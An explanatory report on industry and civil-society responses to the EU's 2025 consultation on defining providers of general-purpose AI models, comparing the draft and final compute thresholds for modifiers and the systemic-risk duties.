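# Industry and civil-society responses to the EU's 2025 consultation on who counts as a provider of a general-purpose AI model

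## What the Commission asked and who answered

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. These models can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into many products. A company that counts as the "provider" of such a model has legal duties, and the European Commission can fine it for neglecting them.

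Many companies that adapt or use someone else's model could not tell from the AI Act whether they were providers. On 22 April 2025 the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises model providers, published a draft answer for comment by noon on 22 May. It called the draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, a working document. In *Commission seeks input to clarify rules for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission invited comments from model providers, companies building AI systems, civil society, academics, other experts and public authorities.

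The Commission published the final guidelines on 18 July 2025. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces the rules for model providers, so companies will have to deal with its interpretation first.

### Models, systems and three roles

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems, so a company can be responsible for a system without being responsible for the model inside it. The distinction comes from recital 97, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles and guide their interpretation. A model is an essential component of a system, but it becomes a system only when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface.

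If a laboratory in Paris trains a language model and sells online access to it under its own name, the laboratory is the provider because it developed the model and placed it on the EU market. It would also be the provider if it had someone else develop the model for it. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. This includes free downloads as well as paid services. The provider's location doesn't matter, so a laboratory in California selling to European customers would be a provider too.

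A software company in Munich then trains the Paris model further (fine-tuning) on German court judgments and sells the result to law firms. This makes the company a downstream modifier. The Paris developer remains the provider of the original model. The main question for the guidance was whether the Munich company becomes the provider of the modified one.

An insurer in Madrid uses the Paris model, unmodified, to run a chatbot that handles customers' claims. The insurer is an integrator, or a "downstream provider" in the Act's terms. It is ordinarily the provider of an AI system and has only the duties that apply to systems, though the Commission's rules for integrators can change this.

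The AI Office also considered cases involving more than one party. If a company commissions a model from a contractor and markets it, the company, not the contractor, is the provider. Uploading a model to an online repository does not make the repository's host the provider. For a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator, but the AI Office wanted to judge consortia case by case.

### What being a provider costs

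Article 53 of the Act contains the basic duties. A provider must draw up technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must give integrators the information they need to build on the model. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Article 54 also requires providers outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they place a model on the market.

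Under the AI Office's approach, a provider writes the documentation and the training summary for each distinct model and updates them for new versions, while one copyright policy can cover all its models. Providers of the most capable models, those with systemic risk, have extra safety duties.

A provider that publishes its model's parameters, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the two documentation duties and does not need a representative, unless the model poses systemic risk. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. These are likely to be the only duties for a small company that fine-tunes an open model and gives the result away, but to write the summary, the company must know what was in its training data.

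### What the Act left open

Under recital 97, general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". Recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to the modification itself. So if the Munich company is a provider at all, it would document its own training run and its court judgments, and could do so by adding to the Paris laboratory's existing paperwork.

Recital 109 sets the extent of a modifier's obligations once it is a provider, but neither recital defines how much change turns an old model into a new one. On a strict reading, a company could become a provider by spending an afternoon fine-tuning a model on a few hundred documents. Hardly any modifier would qualify on a loose reading, and a heavily retrained model could reach customers with nobody responsible for describing what had changed.

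The AI Office rejected the strict reading. It borrowed from the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product law, under which a product may count as new after "important changes or overhauls" to its performance, purpose or type. Because this leaves "important" undefined, the working document proposed a threshold based on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train or modify a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Anyone who modified a model using more than a set amount of compute would be presumed to become a provider.

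Much of the consultation was therefore about measurement. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe (AFME) reproduces the questions in its *Consultation Response* (2025). In the first, the Commission calls a pragmatic metric "highly desirable", then asks whether respondents agree that training compute is currently the best one despite its shortcomings. Others cover the threshold for calling a model general-purpose, the line between a new model and a new version, the treatment of those who modify models, and further examples of placing a model on the market.

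That first question is rather leading, so the yes-or-no answers are a poor guide to what respondents thought, and the explanations under each answer are more informative. AFME, for example, answered "no" but, in its response to the next question, accepted the AI Office's proposed compute threshold of 10^22 FLOP as reasonable for now.

### The dates, and whether they have held

The AI Office had expected to publish the guidelines in May or June 2025. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of member-state representatives, gave its input on 30 June. The guidelines came out on 18 July, 15 days before companies' duties began to apply on 2 August.

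The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list the remaining dates. The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, start on 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

These dates did not change when the EU substantially revised the Act in July 2026. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), but it did not postpone enforcement against model providers. The Commission confirmed the start date two days beforehand, as reported in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from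 the AI Office's first requests for information*.

It is less clear whether the guidelines themselves have changed. The AI Office always expected to update them, and the final text (European Commission, 2025) has a section on review. The official download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is dated 18 July 2025 and lists no later version. Mayer Brown, a law firm, dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026 in one passage and 28 April 2026 in another. The first date looks like a misprint for 2025. The second does not appear on the download page, and the threshold the firm describes for a general-purpose model, 10^23 FLOP, is the one in the 2025 text. The firm's dates are weak evidence for a revision, and the version of 18 July 2025 is the safer one to rely on.

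The AI Office has separately issued FAQs on the model rules. According to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, they cover the definitions of models and systems, among other topics. The FAQs provide further interpretation of the rules, and companies should read them alongside the guidelines.

### Who answered

Five responses to the consultation are on record. AFME represents banks, brokers, investors and other firms in wholesale finance. These firms mostly use general-purpose models as customers, and may fine-tune them or build them into internal tools. BSA (2025), the Business Software Alliance, answered for enterprise software providers and warned that the draft would create "uncertainty, not clarity" for them. CEPIC, which represents picture agencies and photo libraries, links to its answer from its *Guidelines on the scope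 of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Its members' images are the sort of material that ends up in training data, so its interest in who counts as a provider is opposed to that of a company hoping to avoid the label.

The other two are academic. Darch, Sanfilippo and Tibebu of the University of Illinois submitted *Comments on "Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines"*. A team at FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research-infrastructure institute, sent its answer on the last day, according to the institute's announcement, *Regulation of universal AI models* (2025).

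A sixth document, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, is an unsigned paper in the German lobby register (number SG2506230035). The register entry, Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025), lists the filer as Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, Microsoft's German subsidiary, which sent the paper to the German economics ministry on 23 June 2025, a month after the consultation closed. The paper repeats the survey's opening question word for word and answers it, so it may well reuse a submission to the Commission, but neither the paper nor the register entry proves that Microsoft made one. The paper is good evidence of what Microsoft wanted from the guidelines, but it should not count as a consultation response.

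| Body | Whom it represents | Date | Is the answer public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFME | Banks and other firms in wholesale finance | 15 May 2025 | Yes, in full |
| BSA | Enterprise software companies | 21 May 2025 | Yes, as a PDF, with a press release |
| FIZ Karlsruhe | Its own research team | 22 May 2025 | Public announcement |
| CEPIC | Picture agencies and photo libraries | Not given in its notice | Yes, as a linked PDF |
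| Darch and colleagues | Themselves, at the University of Illinois | Not given in the record | Entry in the university's repository |
| Microsoft Deutschland GmbH | Itself | 23 June 2025, to the German economics ministry | Yes, in the lobby register; no proof of filing with the Commission |

The table is a partial list, with no startup association and no digital-rights or consumer group. It omits CCIA Europe and DIGITALEUROPE, two of the main technology trade associations in Brussels. Also missing are the startup and small-business bodies Allied for Startups, France Digitale, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance and the European AI Forum, and the civil-society organisations Open Future, The Future Society, the Future of Life Institute, CDT Europe, BEUC and EDRi. Any of them may have answered, and their views on this draft can't be inferred from what they have argued about other parts of the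 Act.

The Commission's download page has the guidelines in 24 languages and a Communication approving their content, but no consultation responses. These may be available elsewhere. Without a full set of responses or a summary by the Commission, there is no way to know how many organisations answered or what most of them wanted.

Comparing these documents with the final guidelines can show whether the Commission adopted a respondent's position, but not whether the respondent influenced the decision. For example, the AI Office proposed a threshold of 10^22 FLOP for calling a model general-purpose, and AFME accepted that figure, but the Commission then raised it to 10^23. Someone who read only the published answers could easily misjudge the reason. Other respondents may have pushed for the increase, or the Commission may just have revised its calculations. The draft relied on an estimate that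 models with one billion parameters typically take about 10^22 FLOP to train, whereas the final guidelines, as PPC Land reports, cite eight models of 0.6 to 3.8 billion parameters that took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23.

The record also leans towards large businesses downstream of the model developers. Requests from banks and enterprise software firms are fairly easy to trace, while the views of those with the most to lose from a narrow definition of "provider", such as rights holders and the public, are much harder to find.

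### Requests for more time

In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, Microsoft asked the Commission to give signatories of the Code of Practice time beyond 2 August 2025 to implement it, because the Code was late. The Code, a voluntary rulebook that providers can sign to show how they meet their duties, had been due on 2 May 2025, three months before those duties began. Microsoft did not ask to postpone the Act's duties for everyone, and AFME did not ask for any delay.

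The duties began on schedule, but the Commission could not fine providers until August 2026, which gave them something close to a grace period. The Act already set that date when the consultation opened, so it was not a concession to Microsoft or anyone else who commented on the draft. For the first year, the Commission expected providers to collaborate informally with the AI Office's technical staff, and it promised help with compliance, especially for those that had signed the Code.

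## When changing a model makes a company its provider

The AI Office based its compute threshold for companies that modify models on its threshold for the models themselves. It would presume that a model able to generate text or images was general-purpose if training it took more than 10^22 FLOP. If a company modified such a model and placed the result on the market, the Office would presume that the company was the modified model's provider if the modification took more than a third of that figure, or roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP.

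The draft line was the same for every model, however much compute the original developer had used. The European Commission AI Office set it at a third of the "training compute threshold for the original model", but some lawyers overlooked the word "threshold". Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Model Guidelines* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes the draft line as a third of the original model's own compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft with the final text, makes the same mistake and reports that the threshold did not change. The final text actually replaced the fixed line with one that depends on the original model's compute, and for any model above 10^23 FLOP the new line is at least ten times higher.

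### The draft line in practice

The AI Office expected a modification of this size to change a model's behaviour significantly, including its generality and capabilities. Regulators and integrators might need to know about such a change, which justified the documentation duties. The modifier would also have used a lot of data, which justified the copyright policy and the training summary. The AI Office offered no calculation or experiment to support a threshold of a third rather than a tenth or a half. It thought that few modifications were yet large enough to qualify.

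The 10^22 figure came from four unnamed models with 1 to 3.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Their training compute varied fortyfold, from 3 × 10^21 to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The model that used the least compute took about as much to train from scratch as the draft let a company use to modify a model before becoming its provider.

Companies can estimate their compute in two ways. One is to multiply the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. The other, for large language models of the usual design, is a formula:

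compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters.

Suppose the Paris laboratory trained its 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. That took 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If the Munich company then fine-tunes the model on 83 billion tokens of legal text, using 4 × 10^21 FLOP, the company becomes a provider under the draft.

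Eighty-three billion tokens is about eight million court judgments of 10,000 tokens each, so crossing this threshold would take a substantial amount of training. A well-funded company could still do it in about five days with 64 Nvidia A100 chips, at the speed and utilisation that the Commission assumes in one of its examples.

### Compute or capability

BSA called the threshold "arbitrary" for deciding both which models are general-purpose and which modifiers are providers. It also said the AI Office's plan to keep updating the figure would make it hard for smaller companies to plan their investments. BSA wanted a qualitative test that would make a modifier a provider only if the change significantly increased the model's core capabilities and risks. It argued that a company that adjusts a model to filter emails, for example, should not have the same duties as the developer of a large model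 with broad public uses.

BSA found a real fault in the draft, but the example is weak because the fault mainly affects very large models. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model on a million emails of 500 tokens each would take 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the draft threshold. Fine-tuning a 400-billion-parameter model on the same emails would take 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is still below the threshold, although three passes through the emails would exceed it. Because the threshold was fixed, whether a company counted as a provider would have depended on the model's size as well as on what the company did to it.

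FIZ Karlsruhe's *Statement of the Consultation for the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) also rejects compute for both purposes, but largely for the opposite reason, that it would miss too much. The institute's first example doesn't support this concern. It cited OpenAI's o4-mini, which reportedly has about 8 billion parameters, as evidence that capable models already fell below 10^22 FLOP. By the AI Office's formula, a model of that size passes 10^22 FLOP after training on about 200 billion tokens, and two of the smaller models in the draft's annex had trained on 3 trillion or more.

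Its other arguments are better. In distillation, a developer uses a large model to train a small one, and the small model gains capabilities that its own compute figure does not reflect. Giving a model relevant documents or worked examples can also improve its answers without any training. A legal threshold also gives developers a reason to find ways to stay under it.

FIZ Karlsruhe also came closest to arguing that the threshold for treating modifiers as providers was too high. It pointed out that further training can partly remove the restrictions built into a model, and that people share such "uncensored" versions on the model platform Hugging Face. For the most capable models, it gave fine-tuning for disinformation as an example of a modification below the threshold that could change the risks. It said it knew of no modifications above the ordinary threshold that should be exempt from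 provider status.

FIZ Karlsruhe suggested replacing compute with a risk assessment based on how a model might be used, or with a set of standard benchmarks. The AI Office had dismissed benchmarks as too immature. The institute replied that developers already trust them enough to advertise with them, and that few would deliberately score badly to avoid regulation, since this would make their product look worse. If the Commission insisted on compute, the institute wanted two thresholds: a very low one below which no model would count as general-purpose, and a higher one above which every model would. Regulators would weigh other factors for models in between. The two-threshold proposal was probably the most workable alternative, although it would have left companies with models between the thresholds facing the uncertainty that the guidelines were supposed to remove.

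In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, its paper for the German economics ministry, Microsoft described capability evaluations as the best measure but accepted compute for now. It preferred compute to the amount of data because the quality of data matters more than the volume, and because model developers will have to track compute for other purposes anyway. It also asked for a capability test as an optional alternative to compute, but companies would then choose whichever measure kept them from being classed as providers.

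AFME's answers are harder to reconcile. It agreed that compute was the best measure of how much a company had modified a model, but in the same document it objected to classing downstream users as providers "based solely on compute levels". It also called fine-tuning a business-as-usual activity for a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system.

The first two positions are compatible. Compute can measure the size of a change without determining its legal effect, and AFME proposed a second condition, that fine-tuning should count only if it significantly expands the tasks a model can perform or the types of input and output it supports. A company would then become a provider only if it met both conditions. The third position, at least as stated in AFME's executive summary, is incompatible with the first two, because there is no reason to measure fine-tuning if it never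 makes anyone a provider. AFME's detailed answers allow for some fine-tuning to count, and they are probably the better guide to what it wanted.

AFME also asked for an exemption for models that perform narrow, domain-specific tasks. The draft already had a similar exemption for companies whose modified models were no longer general-purpose. But a language model that a bank has fine-tuned to assess credit can usually still translate a letter or write a poem, so many of AFME's members could not have relied on that exemption.

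Rights holders had a different interest in the threshold, because a company that modifies a model but stays below it does not have to publish a summary of its fine-tuning data. With a higher threshold, photographers and publishers learn less about who has used their work. Darch and colleagues, the Illinois academics, called for clear guidance that draws on empirical research, but they take no position on the threshold in the public abstract of their comments.

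### The final rule

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies a model counts as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

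The first sentence of that rule resembles BSA's request, but the AI Office had already used almost the same words in the draft to justify its compute threshold. The Commission made that justification the test and kept compute as the way to measure it. It also referred to a significant "change", whereas BSA and AFME had wanted to count only increases in what a model can do. On the wording alone, a company that put enormous effort into making a model narrower could still count as its provider, unless the resulting model was no longer general-purpose.

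The move from a fixed to a relative threshold matters more. The Commission's reason was that training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed threshold treats models unequally. A relative threshold fixes this because compute is calculated as 6 × parameters × tokens, and the number of parameters cancels out when the modification's compute is divided by that of the original training. For ordinary fine-tuning, the test is therefore whether the modifier has trained the model on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did.

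In the example, a third of 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to train on 5 trillion tokens. The Munich company's 83 billion tokens are now less than 2 per cent of what it would need to become a provider. Its 64 chips would have to run for more than nine months to reach that threshold.

| Line for modifying the 8-billion-parameter model | FLOP | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 3.3 × 10^21 | 69 billion |
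| Final, if the original's compute is known or can be estimated | 2.4 × 10^23 | 5 trillion |
| Final, if it is neither known nor possible to estimate | 3.3 × 10^22 | 694 billion |

Under the relative threshold, the more tokens a model was originally trained on, the more new tokens another company can train it on without becoming its provider. The Commission's annex lists one reference model with 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, and another with 2.5 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens. A modifier could train the smaller model on up to 12 trillion new tokens without becoming a provider, but the larger one on only 4 trillion. It isn't obvious why the length of the original training should decide who writes the documentation.

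AFME had complained that many developers don't disclose their compute. This was a minor problem for the ordinary duties under the draft, because a modifier only had to measure its own compute. Under the final rule, it also needs the original developer's figure. If it cannot be expected to know that figure and cannot estimate it, the last row of the table applies. The threshold is then a third of the general threshold of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

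A company that doesn't know the original model's compute therefore usually faces a lower threshold than one that does, about a seventh as high in the example. This gives modifiers a good reason to find out. They can often estimate the figure for open models, whose developers tend to publish the number of parameters and sometimes the number of tokens. The Commission also relaxed the standard for estimates. In the draft, the AI Office presumed approximations to be valid if they changed the result by less than 5 per cent, while the final guidelines allow an overall error margin of 30 per cent. Microsoft had asked for flexibility, arguing that no standard method of measuring compute exists.

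Some companies that fine-tune a model may not count as modifiers. Many developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface without giving them its weights (the main part of its parameters). The Commission wants to decide case by case whether the customer or the developer has then made the modification, and control over the weights may be an important factor.

### Why the general threshold rose to 10^23

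The Commission explained the tenfold increase in a footnote. The draft's reference list had included models that academics and other non-commercial groups had trained purely for research, which the Commission now considered unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. It dropped the two smallest of the four models, including the one that took 3 × 10^21 FLOP to train, and added six others. It did not attribute the change to any respondent. One of the remaining models, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, is still below the new threshold, so 10^23 is best read as a round figure for a typical model of about a billion parameters.

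The criterion's output types also changed, and it now covers models that generate language, as text or audio, or that turn text into images or video. Like the threshold for modifiers, it is now an "indicative criterion" rather than a presumption. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP is therefore not general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. An unusually versatile model can be general-purpose even if it was trained with less than 10^23 FLOP.

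The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that when the guidelines came out, the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, and another 126 that might be. The count covers models in their own right, so it does not show how many companies had modified one heavily enough to become a provider.

### A developer's changes to its own model

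The draft applied the same 3 × 10^21 threshold to developers who modified their own models. A modification above the threshold produced a "distinct model" rather than a new version of the existing one. If the Paris laboratory had done the Munich company's fine-tuning itself, it would have had to start a second set of documents.

The Commission dropped its earlier approach in the final guidelines. A model's lifecycle now begins with the large pre-training run that builds its general capabilities, and anything the provider later does to it, or has someone else do on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, both before and after release. The Commission reasoned that developers distil models, compress them and merge their weights iteratively, which makes it difficult to say where one model ends and the next begins. FIZ Karlsruhe had made a narrower request, asking the Commission to treat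 distilled and compressed models as derivatives of the original.

The Paris laboratory can train its model on another 5 trillion tokens and still have the same model, while an outsider that does slightly more than this becomes the provider of a new one. The laboratory is already a provider and must keep its documentation up to date throughout the model's life, so the extra training is still documented. An outsider has no such duties until it passes the threshold. Without a threshold, nobody would have to document even a very large modification by an outsider.

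Microsoft objected that, under the draft, a developer might have to update its training summary after a small fine-tune of its own model, while an outsider making the same change would have no obligations. It wanted updates to be required only for distinct models. The Commission left the question of when to update the summary to a separate template.

### What a modifier then owes

The draft and final guidelines follow recital 109 and limit a modifier's ordinary duties to the modification. The copyright policy and training summary, for example, need to cover only the data the modifier used. If the Munich company did become a provider, it would not have to account for the Paris laboratory's 15 trillion tokens. These limits make provider status much less burdensome than BSA's comparison with the developer of a large model suggests, but they do not apply to the extra duties for models with systemic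 risk.

### Criticism and practice since July 2025

Lawyers soon questioned whether compute captures a "significant change". In a July 2025 post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, they reported seeing institutions quickly and materially change the capabilities of open models by fine-tuning them on fairly small datasets. This evidence is anecdotal, but it supports FIZ Karlsruhe's argument and exposes a gap in the final text. If a small fine-tune significantly changes a model, the modifier meets the stated test but not the compute indicator for it. The lawyers advised companies to consider both.

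The Commission has since leaned towards the compute indicator. According to its *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original model's compute, and most fine-tuning falls outside the rules. This offers some reassurance to a company well below the threshold, but the FAQ is no more binding than the guidelines, in which the Commission insists on case-by-case assessment. According to CADE Project's summary of the AI Office's separate FAQ, a modifier's obligations may depend on its operational control over the resulting system as well as on the extent of the modification.

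Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) treats modification as a question of how developers and their licensees should allocate risk by contract. A modifier would be wise to ask for the original model's training compute in writing, because the guidelines apply a fallback threshold when that figure is unknown and can't be estimated. The guidelines do not cover liability under other EU laws. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* examines that liability together with the AI Act.

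The Commission expected more modifiers to exceed the threshold as companies use more compute for modifications. Because the threshold is one-third of the original model's training compute, this will happen only if the compute used for modifications grows faster than the compute used to train the original models. There is no clear sign that the Commission changed the rule in 2026. Its FAQ still gave the one-third figure in April, and in July Mayer Brown listed no change for modifiers among the Digital Omnibus's amendments.

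## When a modified model brings the systemic-risk duties

The ordinary duties of a model provider are mostly paperwork. The provider of a model with systemic risk must also test the model, reduce its dangers and guard it against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. According to the law firm Clifford Chance's briefing *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?*, the drafters of the Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. Under the AI Office's draft, a company that had only modified someone else's model could also have had them.

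### The extra duties

The European Commission lists the extra duties in its FAQ. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning, possibly before training ends, that its model has reached or will reach the threshold. It must evaluate the model, partly by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and mitigate systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its hardware from theft and misuse.

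For a modifier, the scope of the risk assessment matters most. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines*, the working document of April 2025, would limit a modifier's ordinary duties to the modification but extend its systemic-risk duties to the whole modified model. The modifier would have to assess and mitigate that model's risks "anew", using whatever information it had about the original. If the Munich company acquired these duties by fine-tuning a highly capable model on court judgments, it would have to describe the judgments and also work out whether the model endangered public health or security, even though another company had built most of the model's capabilities.

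Mistakes could lead to large fines. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million. The higher figure is the limit, so a modifier with a turnover of €20 million could in theory be fined €15 million rather than €600,000.

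### The draft's two routes

The AI Office proposed two ways for a modifier to acquire the extra duties. Under the first, a company that used more than a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3 × 10^24, to modify a model that already had systemic risk would become the provider of a model with systemic risk. The Munich company's 64 chips would need about ten years to reach that threshold. The AI Office thought it unreasonable to expect the original provider's risk assessment to have allowed for such a large change. It assumed that few or no modifications were yet this large, and called the threshold forward-looking.

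The other route applied when the original model did not have systemic risk. The modifier became the provider of a model with systemic risk if its own compute and the original developer's together exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and if it knew the original figure or should reasonably have known it. The AI Office reasoned that nobody would have assessed the original model for systemic risk, because its developer had no duty to do so. Without this rule, a model could cross the threshold when another company modified it and reach the market unassessed.

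### A change of 2 per cent

Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, and another company modifies it with 2 × 10^23. The total is 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP. The second company would have acquired the full systemic-risk duties for the whole model by adding about 2 per cent to the original compute.

In *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, Microsoft asked for the cumulative route to be removed. It argued that modifiers may have no way to learn how much compute was used to train the original model, because the draft Code of Practice required developers to disclose this only to the authorities. It also argued that the rule could catch small companies whose minor changes were unlikely to increase risk, and that some companies might avoid minor safety improvements to stay below the threshold.

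The AI Office had already dealt with much of the first objection by exempting modifiers that could not be expected to know the figure. But it didn't explain when a company should be expected to know it, and the exemption gave companies a reason not to ask for it.

The objection about small companies is stronger in principle than in practice. A modification of 2 × 10^23 FLOP is 60 times the draft threshold for becoming an ordinary provider, and would take the Munich company's chips more than seven months. The cumulative route had no minimum, so a much smaller modification could also have triggered the systemic-risk duties. But for the 4 × 10^21 FLOP that the Munich company used earlier to be enough, the original model would have had to be within 0.04 per cent of the systemic-risk threshold. Few models would be that close by chance, though a developer that wanted to avoid the duties might stop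 just short of the threshold and leave its customers to cross it.

The same limits apply to the worry about safety improvements. Under the final guidelines, companies can leave evaluations and attack tests out of the compute total but must count any training that updates the model's parameters, including training to make it safer.

Microsoft also wanted the same thresholds for outsiders who modify a model as for developers that modify their own. The draft already treated the two more evenly than this suggests, because developers had to keep counting compute after the main training run and notify the Commission if the total passed 10^25 FLOP. Deleting the cumulative count only for outsiders would have given them an advantage over developers.

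### Safely derived models

Microsoft's preferred alternative was to compare what the original and modified models can do. It pointed to the third draft of the Code of Practice, which did not require signatories to repeat the safety measures for a "safely derived model", meaning a version of a systemic-risk model that had already been through the Code's risk process.

The original model had to be on the market with no unresolved safety flaws, and the modifier had to know enough about its design and risks. The draft Code assumed that this knowledge was available for open-source models. The modified model could not score higher than the original on leading tests of general capability, beyond a negligible margin of error. The modification also had to be unlikely to weaken safeguards, and the modifier had to foresee no new systemic-risk scenarios.

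Microsoft thought the test condition was too strict and proposed requiring only that the modified model score no higher than the original in a majority of relevant categories. It suggested six categories, including autonomy and advanced software engineering. A modified model could meet this condition despite being much better at both, as long as it had not improved in the other four. This would be a big concession, because improvement in those two areas could matter a great deal for risk.

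The proposal would not have helped in the 2 per cent case either, because it covered only models derived from one that had already gone through the systemic-risk process. A model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP normally would not have done so. The proposal was in effect an alternative to the 3 × 10^24 FLOP threshold, which hardly any modifications reached.

### Small changes that weaken safeguards

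The compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to risk when a company uses a little training to remove the model's safeguards. The AI Office asked respondents for examples of modifications below the systemic-risk threshold that significantly changed a model's risks in ways its original provider could not have foreseen. None of the known responses comes from a safety organisation, and AFME skipped the question.

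FIZ Karlsruhe's *Statement of the Consultation for the Commission Guidelines* (2025) contains the only known public answer, which gives fine-tuning for disinformation as an example. The institute did not explain why the original provider could not have foreseen this. It also reproduced the question with a threshold of a third of 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the one in the working document. If that error was in the survey itself, respondents were asked about much smaller modifications than the AI Office intended. The answer raises a serious problem but is weak evidence of how common it is.

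The emphasis on foresight suggests a defence of the AI Office's approach. If the developer of an open model can foresee that others will remove its safeguards, the developer should consider this in its risk assessment before release. But it cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded, and the company that removes the safeguards may have no duties under these rules.

Criticism continued after the consultation, when artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* warned that a compute threshold may miss changes that substantially alter a model's behaviour and risks without much computation. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) describe a more direct approach in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, written for the Commission's in-house research service. Regulators could compare a model's capabilities, or its answers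 to individual questions, before and after the modification. This could detect missing safeguards if the questions included some the original model would refuse to answer. The series of studies that includes this paper informed the final guidelines, according to AI Watch (2025), but the Commission still chose compute as its only numerical indicator for modifiers.

### What the final guidelines kept

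In section 3.2.2 of the final guidelines, the European Commission dropped the cumulative route, as Microsoft had wanted, but did not explain why. It kept only the route for models that already have systemic risk. If a company changes such a model enough to become the provider of the modified version, the Commission presumes that this version also has systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission and take on the extra duties.

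The remaining route now uses the one-third rule for all modifiers. For a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the draft's 3.3 × 10^24. The draft figure now applies only when the original model's training compute is unknown. Modifiers still depend on the original provider's classification of its model, which AFME had complained about.

| Original model's compute | Modification | Draft | Final guidelines |
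|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, known | 2 × 10^23 | Systemic-risk duties | Below the threshold for any provider duties |
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP, known | 3.5 × 10^24 | Systemic-risk duties | Provider duties, probably including those for systemic risk |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP, known | 4 × 10^24 | Systemic-risk duties | Below the threshold for any provider duties |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP, neither known nor possible to estimate | 4 × 10^24 | Systemic-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties |

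The second row is uncertain because section 3.2.2 does not cover it. But the Act's presumption applies to any general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP, and the guidelines' annex counts the compute used to train inherited weights toward the total. A company that becomes a provider under the one-third rule and takes the total past 10^25 would therefore probably have the systemic-risk duties as well. This would happen with any original model above 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP, since adding a third takes it over the threshold.

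In the 2 per cent case, the company would need more than 16 times as much compute to become a provider at all. This would spare it a heavy burden, but a model above 10^25 FLOP could then be on the market without anyone having assessed its systemic risks, an outcome the AI Office had tried to prevent.

The exception is a company that could neither know nor estimate the original model's compute. Its threshold would fall to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the fallback for models without systemic risk, so its modification would make it a provider. Because the model's true total would exceed 10^25 FLOP, a literal reading of the rules would give the company systemic-risk duties that it had no way of knowing about. The draft had exempted companies in this position, and the Commission is very unlikely to have intended the reversal.

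The Commission also dropped the draft's explicit statement that the systemic-risk duties are not limited to the modification. Those duties probably still cover the whole model, because the final text limits only the ordinary duties to the modification and requires a continuous risk assessment for each model with systemic risk. A modifier could try to argue from recital 109 that all its duties are limited to the modification, but a risk assessment of the change alone would make little sense.

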